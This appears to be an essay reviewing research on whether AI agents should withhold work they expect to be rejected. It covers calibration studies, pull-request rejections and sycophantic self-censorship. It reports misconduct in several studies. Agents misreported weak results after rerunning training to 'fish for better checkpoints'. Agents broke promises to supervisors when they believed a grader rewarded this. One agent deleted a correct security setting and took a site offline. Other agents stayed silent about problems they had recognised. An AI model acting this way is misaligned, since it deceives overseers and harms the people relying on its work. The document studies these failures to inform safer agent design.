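Defective work is the simplest case. Among the 600 rejected pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues sampled, 99 failed the project's build or tests, and 34 were incorrect or incomplete. An agent can often detect build or test failures by running the tests. It is less likely to notice that it has misunderstood the task, because it will probably check its work against the same misunderstanding. An agent that finds a defect should first try to fix it. If it can't, and the defect is serious, it should stop and name the defect in its stop report so the overseer can judge whether it really is serious.

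Duplicate work was the most common stated reason in that sample, with 142 cases, while 24 pull requests offered features the maintainers did not want. An agent should search for existing pull requests before it writes any code, so that it can avoid doing duplicate work. If it finds a duplicate only after finishing, it should hold its patch back unless it can point to a real advantage over the other one. Some duplicates appear later, however, and no search would have found them. One maintainer closed a pull request because another pull request had combined a group of related changes, so the project may well have used the work. Whether a project wants a feature is harder to find out by searching, so the agent should ask before building it.

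Policies that bar the work are usually written down. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) covers 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had labelled as "slop", meaning low-value AI-generated work. Maintainers cited a breach of the project's AI policy in 141 cases. An outright ban is a reason to stop, but many policies are narrower. Some projects require contributors to disclose their use of AI, which an agent can do. Others require a description written by a human, in which case the agent should hand the patch to the person who runs it. An agent that treated every rule about AI as a prediction of rejection would withhold work that the project would have considered.

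Matters of taste are much harder to foresee. In 117 cases in Raskin and colleagues' data, the only reason maintainers gave was that the work looked AI-generated. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without requesting further explanation, changes that had passed automated checks. For refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI-written change lower than the human-written one, and 21 rated it higher. For added tests, 81 rated the AI-written change lower and 39 rated it higher. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned additional human explanation.

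An agent can learn such averages but can infer little from them about a particular maintainer. Explicit distrust of AI-written code accounted for only 1.8% of the rejections that Rabbi and colleagues examined, though distrust may also explain some closures for which no reason was given. If a maintainer's preference concerns the form of the work, the agent should adapt to it. In the sample used by *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, every pull request rejected for its size came from an agent, and an agent can split a large change into several small ones. If the maintainer may dislike AI authorship but the project allows it, the agent should disclose the authorship and let the maintainer decide. An agent that withheld sound work because it guessed the maintainer would object would be following a rule the project never adopted.

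The last kind is error by the overseer. Qi and colleagues tested whether rejected fixes delivered the speed-ups they promised. They sampled 30 that reported a measurement, got 23 to run, and compared the code before and after each change on the same workload. They counted a numerical claim as confirmed if the fix achieved at least half of the promised improvement. Six claims were confirmed, four were partly confirmed, and 13 failed. The maintainers were not necessarily wrong to reject the six, since they may have had other objections, such as code that was hard to maintain. But maintainers asked for a measurement in only 3% of all the rejected pull requests.

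Maintainers also accept work that does not do what it promises. Qi and colleagues tested 30 merged fixes under a stricter procedure and found that 18 worked as claimed, three fell short, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. In another fix, an agent tried to avoid repeating a calculation by storing the result, but never stored it. The project's owner merged it after four minutes without comment.

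An agent can seldom know that an overseer is about to reject good work by mistake. It may have evidence that the overseer lacks, such as a careful benchmark, but it may be wrong even when it is sure. Either way, it should deliver the work with the evidence at the top. If it withholds the work, the work goes unused just as if the overseer had rejected it, and nobody else gets the chance to notice the mistake.

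### What rejected work may still be worth

Even a correct rejection can discard something useful. In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) describe an agent for unsolved mathematical problems in which one model writes and revises a proof while another criticises it. They collected 30 open problems from researchers, ran the agent on them, and received expert assessments of 21 results. Five were complete solutions, and two more looked promising but awaited full verification. Of the other 14, eight contained useful partial progress, four made little progress, and two solved an easier problem than the one posed. An overseer who wanted only complete proofs would have rejected all 14, including the eight with useful partial progress.

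In one case, ProofCouncil found a complete solution by an approach the researcher had not expected, and went substantially further than the researcher had thought possible for the project. Nobody rejected this work, but an agent that judged its chances by how closely its approach resembled those that had succeeded before would probably have rated it poorly, and might have withheld it.

ProofCouncil also gives an example of a wrong negative forecast. In FirstProof, a challenge with ten research problems, expert referees judged six of ProofCouncil's solutions correct with at most minor revisions. The agent's own critic had rejected one of those six at every stage, so a rule of withholding whatever the critic rejected would have lost it. The critic did stop incorrect solutions on most of the other problems, but it also approved one proof that the referees rejected.

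Partial results can be valuable. Erdős Problem 539, one of the public problems that Schmitt and colleagues tried, concerns the distinct numbers produced by taking every pair *a* and *b* from a set of *n* positive integers and dividing *a* by the greatest common divisor of *a* and *b*. The goal is to determine how few distinct numbers there can be. The published bounds put the minimum between roughly *n*^(1/2) and *n*^(2/3). ProofCouncil constructed sets that lower the upper bound to *n*^(1/2) multiplied by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of *n*. This settles the exponent at 1/2 but leaves the exact rate of growth open. Two mathematicians had already announced, without publishing a proof, that 2/3 was not the right exponent.

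For code, the evidence largely supports the objection that most rejected work is nothing like this. The typical rejected fix that Qi and colleagues ran made the software only 2% faster, and one submitted as a speed-up made a database query 80 times slower. In Raskin and colleagues' collection of pull requests, maintainers mentioned taking over part of the work in only 12 cases. That is probably an undercount, since maintainers can borrow an idea without mentioning it, and the collection consists of work they had already singled out as bad. But even several times that number would be a small share of the collection.

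The mathematicians in the ProofCouncil trial were also unusually receptive. They had chosen the problems themselves, wanted to see an attempt, and knew enough to recognise a useful fragment. Maintainers who receive a patch they didn't ask for have less reason to search it for good parts.

Rejected work that is rarely useful can still justify delivery if the rare successes are valuable enough, so the average salvage value matters more than the typical one. In the earlier example, a patch is worth two hours and needs half an hour of review. If one rejected patch in a hundred yielded something worth two hours, the stopping threshold would rise only from 0.775 to 0.78. If eight rejected pieces of work in 14 each yielded something worth an hour, as might happen with attempts at open problems, the threshold would exceed 1 and the agent should always deliver. A developer who wants an agent to withhold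 work therefore needs to estimate salvage value for each kind of task, because an estimate based on routine bug fixes would lead the agent to discard too much research.

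## How well agents foresee their own failures

Some rejected work is bad, and an agent could sensibly hold it back if it could tell. Researchers have tested this ability mainly on programming tasks, by asking a model how likely it is to succeed and then checking the result with automated tests. Models usually overestimate their chances, and their estimates poorly distinguish the tasks they solve from the ones they fail.

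### Estimates before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems that typically require changes to several files. A separate agent built on the same model estimated each attempt's chance of success. It gave one estimate before the work began, when it could read the project's code but not run it. It gave three more during the work and one after seeing the finished patch. In another variant, it had to search the patch for bugs before giving its estimate.

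| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted success, finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted success, after bug search | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC, before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC, finished patch | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC, after bug search | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

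The 95% confidence intervals in brackets are wide because each model solved at most 35 of the tasks. Only one of the seven intervals lies clearly above 0.5, the score for guessing. The results are compatible with uninformative estimates, but also with an AUROC above 0.7, which could be high enough to make withholding worthwhile.

Agents clearly overestimated their chances of success. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%. An agent that relied on such estimates would rarely withhold good work, but would deliver most of its bad work.

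Seeing the finished patch did not seem to improve the predictions. In all three models the AUROC was slightly lower afterwards than before the work began, although none of the differences was statistically significant. For a task to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser, the first estimate of success was 45%, with a warning that the agent would need to know the exact name of an internal setting. After seeing a plausible patch, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a patch that looks right distracts the model from what makes the task hard. If so, agents' predictions are least reliable when they have to decide whether to deliver.

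Agents' estimates of success often fell during the work, but the drop was mostly no help in telling which attempts would fail. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, below its true success rate of 27%. It fell by 46 percentage points on attempts that succeeded and by 38 on attempts that failed, whereas a useful estimate would have fallen more on the failures. An estimate of 17% success means an 83% chance of failure, which is above the 77.5% stopping threshold from the earlier example, so an agent that applied the threshold at that point would have abandoned many attempts that were going to succeed. Gemini may be a partial exception, because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work.

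Asking the models to look for bugs lowered their estimates. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by about the same amount on good patches (11 points) as on bad ones (12 points), which improved its calibration but made it no better at telling good patches from bad. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates produced much better calibration than the bug search did. The other two models' estimates fell further on bad patches than on good ones, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini and 16 against 8 for Claude, but those differences could be due to chance.

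When the bug search works, it can identify a specific bug. One patch for Open Library, an online book catalogue, added a field to a list of data to fetch. The ordinary review gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug search gave it 25% because it found that a later step would leave the field out of the results, and the patch failed. The search raised the cost of an estimate from $0.23 to $0.52 per task, which is a small increase if it sometimes saves a maintainer half an hour.

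### What overconfidence costs

The GPT-5.2-Codex figures imply an average forecast of a 27% chance of failure, compared with an actual failure rate of 65%. Suppose the overseer rejects every failed patch and accepts every other one, and take the example with a stopping threshold of 61%: an accepted patch is worth 120 minutes, a review takes 30, a stop report takes 3 to read, and the overseer's answer to the report is worth 20. The agent delivers because 27% is well below the threshold. Delivering is worth 0.35 × 120 − 30 = 12 minutes on average and stopping is worth 20 − 3 = 17, so the agent's overconfidence loses 5 minutes a task. At Gemini's actual failure rate of 78%, delivering instead of stopping loses about 21 minutes a task.

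If the overseer's answer has no value, the threshold rises to 77.5%. Delivering is then right even at a 65% chance of failure, so the GPT agent's overconfidence does no harm on average.

Correcting the average forecast would recover the 5 minutes, but only by making the agent stop every time. To do better, the agent has to discriminate between patches that will fail and patches that will succeed. Suppose it withholds 58% of its failures and 42% of its successes, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.58. The average result rises from 17 minutes a task to 19. An agent that always correctly predicted which patches would fail would get about 43. Most of the potential gain from withholding here therefore depends on discrimination, and poor discrimination is much harder to fix than a constant bias.

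### How models act on their estimates

An agent that overestimates its chances of success might still act cautiously, or it might ignore its estimates. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments relevant to this. In the first, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta predicted whether they could solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most distinguished tasks they could solve from those they couldn't better than chance. More capable models were not generally better at telling the two apart, but the Claude models did improve with capability.

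The second experiment offered models a series of programming contracts. A model could accept or decline each one, earning $1 for a correct solution and losing $1 for an incorrect one. Each of the 512 runs had nine contracts, and the model could see its earlier decisions and their results. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, as would declining every contract, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

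GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour as failures accumulated, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the contracts it was offered. Its profit rose because it became choosier, even though its AUROC did not improve. This suggests that even a modest ability to predict failure can help an agent once it has failed often enough to adjust its cutoff. But every model still predicted success more than half the time after failing on half of the tasks it had seen.

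The models' choices were roughly rational given what they predicted. Each model mostly accepted contracts when its stated probability of success was above some cutoff and declined the rest. The cutoffs were somewhat cautious, requiring better than even odds to risk a dollar. The models accepted too many bad contracts because they overestimated their chances of success. This is fairly good news for decisions about withholding work, because better forecasts should improve them. However, the models had to give the probability and the decision in a single reply, without reasoning beforehand, which may have made the two agree more closely than they would in ordinary work.

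In the third experiment, ten models worked through 499 larger software problems and estimated their chance of success after every command. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas the estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 fell in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. This may be because Barkan and colleagues asked the working model about itself, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to judge unfinished work. Only four of the ten models predicted the result significantly better after finishing than after the first command. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

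A model's cutoff can be as poor as its forecast. In experiments on eight models, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had each model predict a human decision, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then choose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. To study the cutoff separately from the model's confidence, they told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was in cases of that kind. They then worked out the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they called its implicit threshold.

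The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted trend, the model would escalate more than half of its predictions even if they were certain to be right. GPT-5-nano, which is smaller than GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%. If an error is four times as bad as escalating, the right threshold is 75%, so GPT-5-mini would act too often and GPT-5-nano would escalate too often.

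When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju left out the accuracy figure, the models' escalation rates implied overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Mixtral 8x7B had the most inflated estimate of its own accuracy, at 97%, but still escalated readily because its threshold was so high. A developer therefore can't conclude that an agent's forecasts are sound just because it stops at about the right rate, since an error in its threshold may be offsetting an error in its forecasts.

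The cutoff seems easier to fix. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju restored the accuracy figure, told GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as escalating, and let it reason more, its share of correct decisions rose from 65% to 87%. These changes improved how the model used a probability it was given, which is a different skill from estimating one.

### Results from late 2026

Newer models are better at the tasks themselves, but there is still little evidence that they forecast their own failures well. In October 2026, *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary) tested three models on tasks that an agent completes by typing commands, such as configuring a server or processing data. Two of the models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, are small enough to run on a consumer device. The third, GLM-5.2, is a much larger model with publicly available weights. Each model read the task description and stated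 its chance of success before starting.

| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success, TBLite | 73% | 55% | 42% |
| Overestimate, TBLite | 13 points | 22 points | 38 points |
| Actual success, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62% | 32% | 22% |
| Overestimate, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 15 points | 24 points | 41 points |

All three models lowered their estimates on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the harder benchmark, but not by enough. On one of its tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved the task in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B solved it in none.

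A weaker model's larger overestimate partly reflects its lower success rate, so Suvarna and colleagues also report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and an agent that always said 50% would score 0.25. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 and the small models scored 0.30 and 0.40. GLM-5.2 would have done slightly better, scoring about 0.20, by saying 73% for every task. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, every estimate made before or after the work scored above 0.25, including those that followed a bug search.

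Models did better when they could compare several attempts at the same task. Suvarna and colleagues took 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each TBLite task, had a model score each one from its log, and selected the attempt with the highest score. A random choice would have been correct 42% of the time. GLM-5.2's choices were correct 65% of the time, against 85% for a judge that always found a correct attempt if there was one. An agent could use this ability to deliver only its best attempt, without taking more of the overseer's time. But the agent still wouldn't know whether that attempt was good enough to deliver. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once in 32 attempts but judged 31 of them successful.

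GLM-5.2 was well behind the leading systems, the best of which solved 87% of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Comparable forecasts from the strongest models of late 2026 are hard to find. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) evaluated 15 models released over two years and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. They name predictability, which includes calibration and discrimination, as one of the two areas that most need research.

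The results also vary a lot with what the model has to judge. *EmbodiedMonitor* (November 2026) tested agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings and reports AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.93 across eight models and several kinds of self-assessment. These scores measure how well a model's confidence separated its correct judgments about its own progress from its incorrect ones. They are useful for deciding which progress reports to check, but a model can judge its current progress correctly without knowing whether it will finish the task.

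A model that forecasts its failures poorly may still have the relevant information. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared predictions based on the probabilities a model assigned to its own output with predictions based on its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing that output. A method using the activations gave the best AUROC and Brier score in all nine combinations of model and environment. A developer with access to the activations might therefore predict failure better from them than from what the agent says. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) explores using task outcomes to train the confidence an agent states.

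### Seeing a problem and continuing anyway

An accurate forecast helps only if the agent acts on it. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) altered ordinary tasks so that nobody could properly complete them. One task was to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 such tasks, but it also stopped, gave the right reason and avoided inventing a result in only 26.

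Chen and colleagues then searched for a better harness, the instructions and software that surround the model, without changing the model. When they selected only for proper stopping, the score on the tasks used in the search rose from 45% to 94%. In a separate test with retail customer-service tasks, a harness selected the same way did no better at stopping on new impossible tasks, and it completed only 9 of the 32 possible tasks, down from 19. The retail figures are rough because each task was run only once, but the drop is large. Selecting for stopping alone can evidently make an agent worse at tasks it could have finished.

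An agent may also recognise that a result is weak and not say so in its report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a technique for training AI models. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time. The benchmark for success was a recent human invention that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's achieved no real improvement.

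Both agents' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Their working records show that both had recognised this would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In the write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing and Sol did not mention its own at all. Epoch AI's researchers had to check each result themselves.

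Neither agent had to forecast whether anyone would reject its work, so the experiment doesn't measure calibration. But both had noted the problem and left it out of their favourable reports, so better forecasting would not have helped the researchers. A developer who relies on an agent's rejection forecast needs the agent to report it honestly as well as estimate it accurately.

### From failing a task to being rejected

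In nearly all of these experiments, agents predicted whether their work would pass a test. To forecast rejection, an agent must also estimate how often the overseer rejects work that fails and work that succeeds. Take the hypothetical overseer who rejects 90% of flawed patches and 32% of sound ones. If 65% of an agent's patches are flawed, the overseer will reject 0.65 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.32, or about 70% of them. An agent that knew both rejection rates but put its own failure rate at 27% would forecast about 48%. Because the overseer accepts some flawed patches and rejects some sound ones, the agent's 38-point error about its failure rate becomes a 22-point error in its rejection forecast. The forecast is still below a 0.61 threshold, while the actual rejection rate is above it.

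The agent also has to know what the overseer would do with failed work. The benchmarks count a patch that needs one small correction as a complete failure, though a maintainer might use most of it. If an agent accurately predicted its chance of failing a test and treated that as the chance of total rejection, it would withhold too much from such a maintainer. The agents' overconfidence counteracts this error because it leads them to underestimate their chance of failing.

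The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues is more relevant because people who had set the research problem gave the final verdict. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, were right that their papers fell short. Their reviewing tool also found many of the faults that the human graders later raised. For example, one grader complained that the personality traits in an experiment looked hand-picked, and the same word had appeared in the tool's review.

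But the tool was too lenient, mostly returning "Weak Reject" for papers that the human graders rejected outright. It also listed the most damaging faults among many minor ones without ranking them. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of changing their approach. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

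Both agents cited an outside reviewing tool's recommendation to accept early drafts in their final reports, although their other reviewers were much more negative. An overseer who read only that recommendation would have had a misleading impression of the papers.

Before the experiment, twelve of the researchers' collaborators had also made forecasts, without seeing the research questions. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Two papers are too few to show whether that was a good forecast. The agents gave verdicts without probabilities, so we can't measure their calibration either. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions by their own methods. Both facts may have made them harder to please. In a better test, agents would estimate the probability of total rejection for each of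 many pieces of work before overseers judged it. The sample would include some work that the overseers went on to use.

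## When the agent forecasts the overseer's taste instead of the work's quality

If developers train agents to stop whenever they expect rejection, some agents may learn to hold back bad news instead of bad work. The consultant's agent, for example, might withhold a sound report because it would displease the client.

An agent engages in sycophantic self-censorship when it withholds work or findings it judges to be sound because it expects the overseer to dislike them, and would have delivered them to an overseer it expected to be pleased. A developer can therefore test for this behaviour by keeping the work the same and changing the overseer. Leaving one unwelcome figure out of an otherwise complete report counts as self-censorship, but obeying a project's ban on AI-written code does not.

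*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for conversations. It defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment that the model ought to correct or qualify. This includes leaving out a relevant concern. Agreeing with a correct claim or respecting a genuine preference is not sycophancy.

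### Two forecasts of 80%

An overseer may reject work whether it is defective or sound, so the rejection forecast has two parts:

P(reject) = P(defective) × P(reject if defective) + P(sound) × P(reject if sound)

Suppose one agent has a patch that fails a test for reasons the agent can't work out, and its overseer is good at telling sound patches from bad ones. Another agent has the consultant's report, and its client rejects almost anything that criticises the project.

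| | Patch | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the work is defective | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Chance of rejection if defective | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Chance of rejection if sound | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Rejection forecast | 0.803 | 0.798 |
| If rejected, chance that it was sound | 2% | 89% |
| If accepted, chance that it was defective | 59% | 6% |

Both forecasts are about 80%. With the values from the first patch example, where accepted work is worth 120 minutes, the stopping threshold is 77.5%, so both agents should stop under the formula.

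This is good advice for the patch. The formula understates the case for stopping because it assigns a value of 120 minutes to everything the overseer accepts, even though most of what this overseer would accept is defective.

It is bad advice for the report. The formula treats the client's reaction as fixed, but the agent can influence it by putting the strongest evidence first. If that lowers the chance of rejecting a sound report from 79% to 76%, the forecast falls below the threshold. If the chance drops to 50%, the forecast falls to about 54%, and delivering gains 26 minutes on average. Better presentation can't bring the forecast for the patch below the threshold, because it would still be 78.3% even if the overseer accepted every sound patch.

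The formula also assigns no value to a warning that the client rejects at first but remembers a month later. The agent doesn't have to deliver the whole report to give that warning. It can send a short message saying that the project will probably lose money and giving the main figure behind that conclusion, which would take no longer to read than a stop report.

The weak point in this reasoning is the agent's estimate that its work is sound, since agents usually overestimate their success. An overconfident agent could blame every expected rejection on the overseer's taste and deliver a lot of poor work. It should therefore support its estimate with something the overseer can check, such as a calculation or a test result. An overseer might also reject sound work because reviewers are inconsistent, not only because of taste. Still, wrongly staying silent is the bigger mistake, because it may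 leave the client to fund a failing project, whereas wrongly speaking up wastes a few minutes or, at worst, a review.

### Does training on rejection teach this silence?

Training may teach an agent to withhold sound work because its overseers would dislike it. Overseers reject some sound work for that reason. If training penalises rejection as heavily as it rewards acceptance, an agent that expects rejection scores better by stopping than by delivering, whether the work is a patch or a report. The agent learns what its graders dislike and keeps withholding it, even from people who would want to know.

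The first step assumes that human verdicts depend substantially on taste. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this in three datasets in which people chose between AI responses. People preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference for agreement also appeared where the user was right.

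The averages combine groups of judges that differed widely in how much they rewarded flattery. When a user made a false moral or interpersonal claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which collected judgments from people in five countries, judges favoured the less agreeable response by 2.3 points. The data probably understate the bias against unwelcome reports, since a person comparing two chatbot replies has less at stake than a client whose favourite project is failing.

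Training could also magnify a small bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses training on human preferences mathematically and finds that, to a first approximation, a model becomes more inclined to endorse users' beliefs if responses that endorse them earn a higher average reward than responses that don't. By the same reasoning, an agent will learn to stop more often on any kind of work where stopping earns a higher average reward than delivering. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) suggests that such gaps arise because the same reward signal mixes displeasure at errors with displeasure at social discomfort. The paper proposes this mechanism to explain earlier findings of sycophancy.

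One direct test found a modest effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than in models whose judges were told to downplay those values. The researchers had picked values likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. Values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

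### Models that side with their graders

The argument also assumes that a model will learn its grader's tastes and follow them against the wishes of the people it works for. The best evidence on this comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The study examined four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies of the model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

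When users and a grader want the same thing, a model that serves its users behaves the same as one that only pleases its grader. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues gave models false beliefs. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers describing a world where OpenAI's automated grader favours one way of building a list in Python and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader wants, the belief about the grader must be driving the choice. They repeated this with two other coding style choices, and with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law in place of the users.

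Later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, on average across 14 coding evaluations, regardless of which party the grader was in conflict with. This increase was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on a set of more realistic programming exercises. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the model's leanings changed comparatively little during training.

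The researchers then tested honesty by making an agent promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it later needed to finish its task. One set of documents taught that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other taught the reverse.

| Share of runs in which the agent broke its promise | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
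| Grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 points to 78. The researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a more obvious case. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, and the model answered 4 after noticing a stray block of data that described a grader rewarding even numbers.

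When a developer trains an agent on overseers' verdicts, those verdicts are the grade, so an agent trained by reviewers who dislike bad news might withhold bad news even from a client who has asked for it. *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* reports evidence that models side with the grader more as training goes on, but that evidence comes from a single training run of one model family, mostly on short tasks, and Højmark and colleagues didn't test whether a model would withhold finished work. In the paper's online discussion, one of the researchers agreed that the same method could measure sycophancy, which they had not explored. To test for self-censorship, researchers could teach two copies of a model opposite beliefs about whether the grader welcomes unfavourable findings, then compare what each leaves out.

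### What agents do when they expect or meet displeasure

*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this kind of silence. It adds plausible but wrong advice to tasks from six benchmarks. In one customer-service task, a simulated airline passenger insists that an upgrade to business class will solve the problem. The advice lowered scores in nearly every combination of model and benchmark. In the worst case, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on a set of command-line tasks fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.

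On the customer-service tasks, the researchers compared the agent's written reasoning with what it told the customer. In conversations where the agent had recognised the problem in its reasoning, three Gemini models expressed no disagreement to the customer in 23.0%, 33.8% and 30.8% of cases.

However, fear of annoying the customer does not obviously explain the silence. Silence became less common, at 14.5%, 25.9% and 26.2%, when the simulated customer kept insisting until the agent explained the problem. Telling the agents to expect such customers and defend their reasoning reduced it further, to between 7.5% and 10.1%. Across the benchmarks, agents that followed bad advice had usually accepted it without examining it (54% to 89% of cases, depending on the model). Fewer expressed doubts and complied anyway (2% to 19%). Much of the apparent deference in these results is therefore a failure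 to notice the problem, which training an agent to speak up would not fix.

Agents also give up sound work when somebody criticises it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that had completed or inherited correct work by falsely blaming that work for a later fault. The agents could not check the accusation, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged its work in 12.5% of runs and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60%. In one case, an infrastructure lead blamed an approved security certificate setting for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement existed, but deleted the setting anyway and took the website's secure connection offline.

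Some of the stronger models damaged correct work after a complaint, even though they had found evidence supporting it. Claude Opus 5 did so in about 20% of runs, and in more than half of those it had first cited the supporting evidence. An agent may therefore abandon its work even when it correctly judges the work to be sound. These agents were responding to an actual complaint, though, whereas an agent that censors itself reacts to a complaint nobody has made yet. For two of the models, an instruction to require new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work cut the share of damaging runs from 42% to 13%.

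An agent is sometimes right to yield to the objections it expects. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models under pressure have room to finish their reasoning, they correct their own mistakes more often than they abandon correct answers. An agent that imagines its overseer's objections may likewise discover a real flaw. The split forecast helps to show whether the agent has learned something about the work, which would raise its estimate that the work is defective, or only about the overseer, which would raise only its estimate that sound work will be rejected.

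Trying to improve the forecast could make self-censorship worse. The easiest way to help an agent predict rejection is to tell it more about its overseer. But when Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points on average across 14 models. A developer could limit the effect by asking the agent to estimate the work's soundness before it sees anything about who will read it.

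### Snap approval and considered approval

Some researchers think predicted approval is a good basis for an agent's decisions. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagines an agent called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length (for a few hours, in one version), and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't actually rate any of the actions, so he can oversee many agents at once.

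The client would throw the report away on a snap judgment but might be grateful for it after an afternoon with the figures. Suppose both overseers, after careful consideration, would reject 95% of defective work and 15% of sound work. The forecast for the patch becomes 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.87, and the forecast for the report becomes 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.23. The snap forecasts were almost identical, but these differ enough to show that the agent should withhold the patch and deliver the report.

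Unfortunately, the verdicts available for training are mostly snap judgments. Christiano argues that if an apathetic overseer rated actions superficially, the agent would merely become lackadaisical, and the overseer would soon notice. That is less reassuring when the agent withholds work, because an overseer can easily fail to notice that a report never arrived. An agent might also persuade itself that the client would agree with it after enough thought. That belief would be a poor reason to act against the client's wishes, but it is a reasonable basis for sending a report, which the client can still reject.

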